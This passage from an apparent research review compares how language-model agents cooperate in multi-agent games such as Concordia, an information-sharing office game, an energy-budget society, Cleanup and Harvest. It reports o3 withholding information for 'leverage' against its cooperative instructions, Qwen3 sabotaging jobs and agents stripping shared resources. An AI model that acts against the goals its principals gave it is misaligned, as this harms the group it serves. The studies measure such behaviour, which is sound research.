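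Network size is also much harder to isolate in language models. In each comparison, Leibo and colleagues changed the number of hidden units and kept the rest of the agent the same. Language models of different sizes usually also differ in training data, training method, and behaviour such as how long they reason before acting. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with people in economic games. People cooperate at rates of roughly 20 to 50 percent in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, but every model either cooperated far more than that or not at all. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds differences in cooperation across both companies and generations of models. In a comparison of only a few models, one unusual model can therefore determine whether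 the larger ones appear more cooperative.

### The Concordia contest

The successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest took place at NeurIPS 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Of the 197 people who took part, 25 teams submitted a final agent. The agents played in Concordia, a simulator in which everything happens in text. Each agent writes what it wants to do, and a language model in the role of "game master" decides what happens next. The contest had five worlds:

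| World | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Play Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with time to talk before each choice |
| Pub Coordination | Try to meet friends at the same pub, though each has a favourite and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages, which works only if enough workers join |
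| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, then keep to it |

As in Melting Pot, the submitted agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority among unfamiliar agents, and the final scenarios were not public. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that also benefited others. They also included some uncooperative agents to check whether the submitted agent could be exploited.

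Every agent had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the surrounding code, which determined, for example, what the agent remembered and how it prepared its decisions. The contest therefore compared agent designs rather than the capability of the underlying models.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores possible in each scenario. In one scenario the average was close to 0.9. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring agents to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues used measurement layouts, the method from the reanalysis of the 2023 contest, and found that the top entries differed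 from the organisers' baseline agent mainly in their skill at persuasion. Only five entries clearly outperformed that baseline.

The five best entries and the baseline then played one another. The earlier round's winner finished last by Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, and fourth by three other ranking methods. The new winner had placed fourth in the earlier round. An agent's rank depended heavily on its partners, even though all six agents used the same language model.

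The low average is weak evidence about what language models can do now. Gemma 2 was already a small model in 2024, and it sometimes gave replies unrelated to the situation. Several teams also reported that their agents did much better in the public scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their designs too closely to those scenarios. Because the code and the model are separate, researchers could test capability much better than the contest did by running the same 25 designs with models of several sizes.

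### When helping costs nothing

A low score in Concordia doesn't show whether an agent was unwilling or unable to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut try to separate the two with a simple office game. Ten agents, all running on the same model, play for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

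A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending a piece of information is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent is prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. An agent gains nothing by withholding information, so greed and fear are both zero and the game is not a social dilemma. The results therefore can't show what these models would do if helping others reduced their own revenue.

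The best policy is to request everything missing, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each agent then finishes its two tasks every two rounds, so the group finishes 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy completed 204 on average, slightly more because the pieces gradually spread among the agents.

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models released in 2025. They measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ratings did not predict how many tasks a group completed (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent.

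With only eight models, though, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. The number of completed tasks also depends on both willingness to share and skill at requesting and submitting, so it does not measure cooperation alone.

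To tell these apart, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program sent all the necessary requests, poor results should mean that agents withheld information. When it answered every request truthfully, poor results should mean that agents were bad at asking or at submitting. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the optimum. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which agents earned $1,000 for each piece they shared.

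| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated | Change in output with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% |
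| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +20% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking. o3 was good at asking but didn't share readily, and it came close to the optimum when it didn't depend on other copies of itself to reply. The notes agents wrote before acting support this interpretation. About 39 percent of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

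The researchers also conclude that o3-mini was unwilling to share, but this is much less convincing. When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests, and only 0.1 percent of its notes contained such language. Its output fell from 50 to 17 percent when the program took over the requests, even though this should have made the game easier. Perhaps the agents couldn't cope with so many incoming messages. In that version, they also submitted only 61 percent of the tasks they could have finished, so the test did not measure sharing alone.

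The payment for sharing, a tenth of what a task earned, almost tripled o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, though this was still only half the optimum. The best-performing models hardly changed, since they were already sharing. Payment gives even a selfish agent a reason to help, so o3's improvement fits the idea that it had been unwilling. But some of the gain came from better execution, since o3 answered only slightly more requests than before (69 percent, up from 60) while the share of finishable tasks it submitted rose from 45 to 77 percent.

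GPT-5-mini's output doubled when agents were given a short instruction to request, send and submit promptly, a larger gain than payment produced. The instruction is both guidance on how to play and a reminder to share, so this result doesn't distinguish inability from unwillingness either.

### Small and larger models on an energy budget

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, varied the size of the models within one group and made thinking expensive. Five agents, each running on a different model, live off the same supply of jobs for 30 rounds. The jobs are multiple-choice questions that pay 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. Each round, the agents first recommend actions to one another. Each then attempts a job, donates energy or stays idle. They pay for all the text they generate, measured in tokens (words or pieces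 of words):

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √size

Size is in billions of parameters, so 1,000 tokens cost 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. An agent that runs out of energy becomes inactive until another agent donates some. The researchers ran the simulation five times with instructions to maximise one's own energy and five times with instructions to maximise the group's:

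| Model (parameters) | Rounds active, own goal | Rounds active, group goal | Earned per unit spent, own goal | Earned per unit spent, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4 billion) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (4 billion) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

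Agents with the individual goal never donated. With the group goal, donations made up 29 percent of Gemma's actions, and almost all of the group's donations went to the two largest models, which stayed active longer as a result. Some of the donors ran out of energy.

The donations probably reduced the group's total energy, which the agents were supposed to maximise. The largest model recovered only 0.36 units for each unit it used, so a donation of 100 units would leave the group with 64 fewer. An agent good at maximising the group's energy would have left the largest model inactive. The smaller models followed the instruction to cooperate but misjudged when helping was worthwhile.

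The larger models were at a disadvantage partly because the formula deducted more units per token from them. When Hansen and colleagues removed this penalty, no agent ran out of energy or donated, but the two larger models still earned the least per unit used. The two Qwen3.5 models offer the closest comparison of size alone because they come from the same family, whereas any differences involving the other models could be due to family instead of size. With the individual goal and no penalty, the larger Qwen3.5 model used 153 units per round (roughly 10,200 tokens) and the smaller one used 71 (roughly 4,700 tokens).

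In another variant, an agent could use its turn and 10 units of energy to make a job worthless. Only Qwen3 did this, four times in all. The rarity of sabotage is fairly weak evidence of peacefulness, because a sabotaged job is worthless to the saboteur too, so a selfish agent has no reason to spoil one. In Gathering, by contrast, an agent that removes its rival gets the apples to itself. Agents with the individual goal did, however, more often recommend that several others attempt the same job, which would make them split the reward.

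### Cleanup and Harvest

Guo and colleagues tested eight newer models in *OpenSocialJax*, which makes Cleanup and Harvest harder by adding hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and how fast it grows back. Each model played three series per game. In each series, five copies of the model play five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and hidden rules. Each copy is told to maximise its own score and can't talk to the others. After each trial, every agent condenses its notes into a short list of lessons for the next.

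Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. In OpenCleanup, almost every model did better in the second trial than in the first, but for several the improvement did not last. To see how widely the agents shared the work, the researchers calculated an effective number of cleaners:

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²)

where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning. The result is 5 if everyone cleans equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60 percent and the other four do 10 percent each, it is 2.5.

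The number of cleaners fell over the five trials for nearly every model. This can mean that agents have specialised, and teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both total cleaning and returns high. Both declined in teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After a good trial, some agents decided to leave the cleaning to others. GPT-6-Sol was one of only two models that clearly did better than a simple greedy program in OpenHarvest, so success in one game did not guarantee cooperation in the other.

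In OpenHarvest, no team made the apples last for a full trial. Ignorance of the rules does not explain this well, because the prompt said that a bare patch never recovers, and most models discovered a similar share of the hidden rules. Most teams stripped the orchard early in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5's agents waited for apples to regrow and kept the orchard going much longer through the second trial, after which the apples ran out sooner each trial. From the third trial on, nearly all of these agents had concluded that holding back was pointless because others would eat the apples anyway.

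Perolat and colleagues' learners also did well in Harvest at first and then worse, because they became better at finding apples. The language-model agents' results fell instead because the agents became more pessimistic about one another. The five agents were copies of one another, and all would have earned more if they had all continued to wait.

The researchers then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even after noticing that others had almost stopped. It earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped limiting its harvest, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the weaker teams had.

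The model and its instructions were the same in both games, so the difference must come from the games. One agent alone can clean the river for everybody, but restraint in the orchard achieves little unless most of the group joins in.

### Programs for Gathering and Cleanup

Gallego asked two models to write programs for ten players in Gathering and Cleanup. Each model saw how its program had performed and revised it three times. The table gives the whole group's reward per step for the first program and for the last one, when the model received measures such as equality along with the reward:

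| Game and program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering, first | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Gathering, last | 3.53 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, first | −1.01 | 0.45 |
| Cleanup, last | 1.37 | 2.75 |

Gemini wrote the better programs in both games, and its final Gathering program shared the apples almost equally among the players. In 2017, the more capable learners in Gathering were more aggressive. The two results are compatible because Gallego removed the rivalry between players. All ten ran the same program, and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so an attack could only hurt another copy and waste time. Even so, some programs written without the extra measures included elaborate combat routines.

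The extra measures helped most in Cleanup, where a low reward can have two opposite causes. Either too few players clean and apples stop growing, or too many clean and lose reward because each use of the cleaning beam deducts a point. In the first case players stop finding apples as the episode goes on, and in the second the cleaners earn much less than the others. A model given these measures can distinguish the two cases and add or remove cleaners accordingly.

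### Shared resources and the size of the group

Groups of language-model agents also often exhaust the shared resource in GovSim, a simulation of a commons. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisits GovSim with models as small as half a billion parameters. It describes how the original study prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. With this addition to the prompt, the same models that would otherwise have exhausted the resource within a few steps could make it last for the whole simulation.

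Group size can also matter. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for three repeated games, including one about a shared resource, with half the prompts asking for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the model and attitude that earned other users more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the group's total reward was low.

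The rules of the resource game suggest why. Each player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much, and the rest then grows back. With 4 players and a full stock of 16, a restrained player takes 2 and a greedy one takes 4. If one player is greedy, the stock recovers only to 13.5, so a restrained share in the next round is about 1.7. With 64 players and a stock of 256, the greedy player again takes 4 instead of 2, but the next restrained share is still 1.98. The group's total loss is similar, but the greedy player bears much less of it in the larger group. In large groups, a user who copies the highest earners will therefore usually copy selfish strategies, whichever model wrote them.
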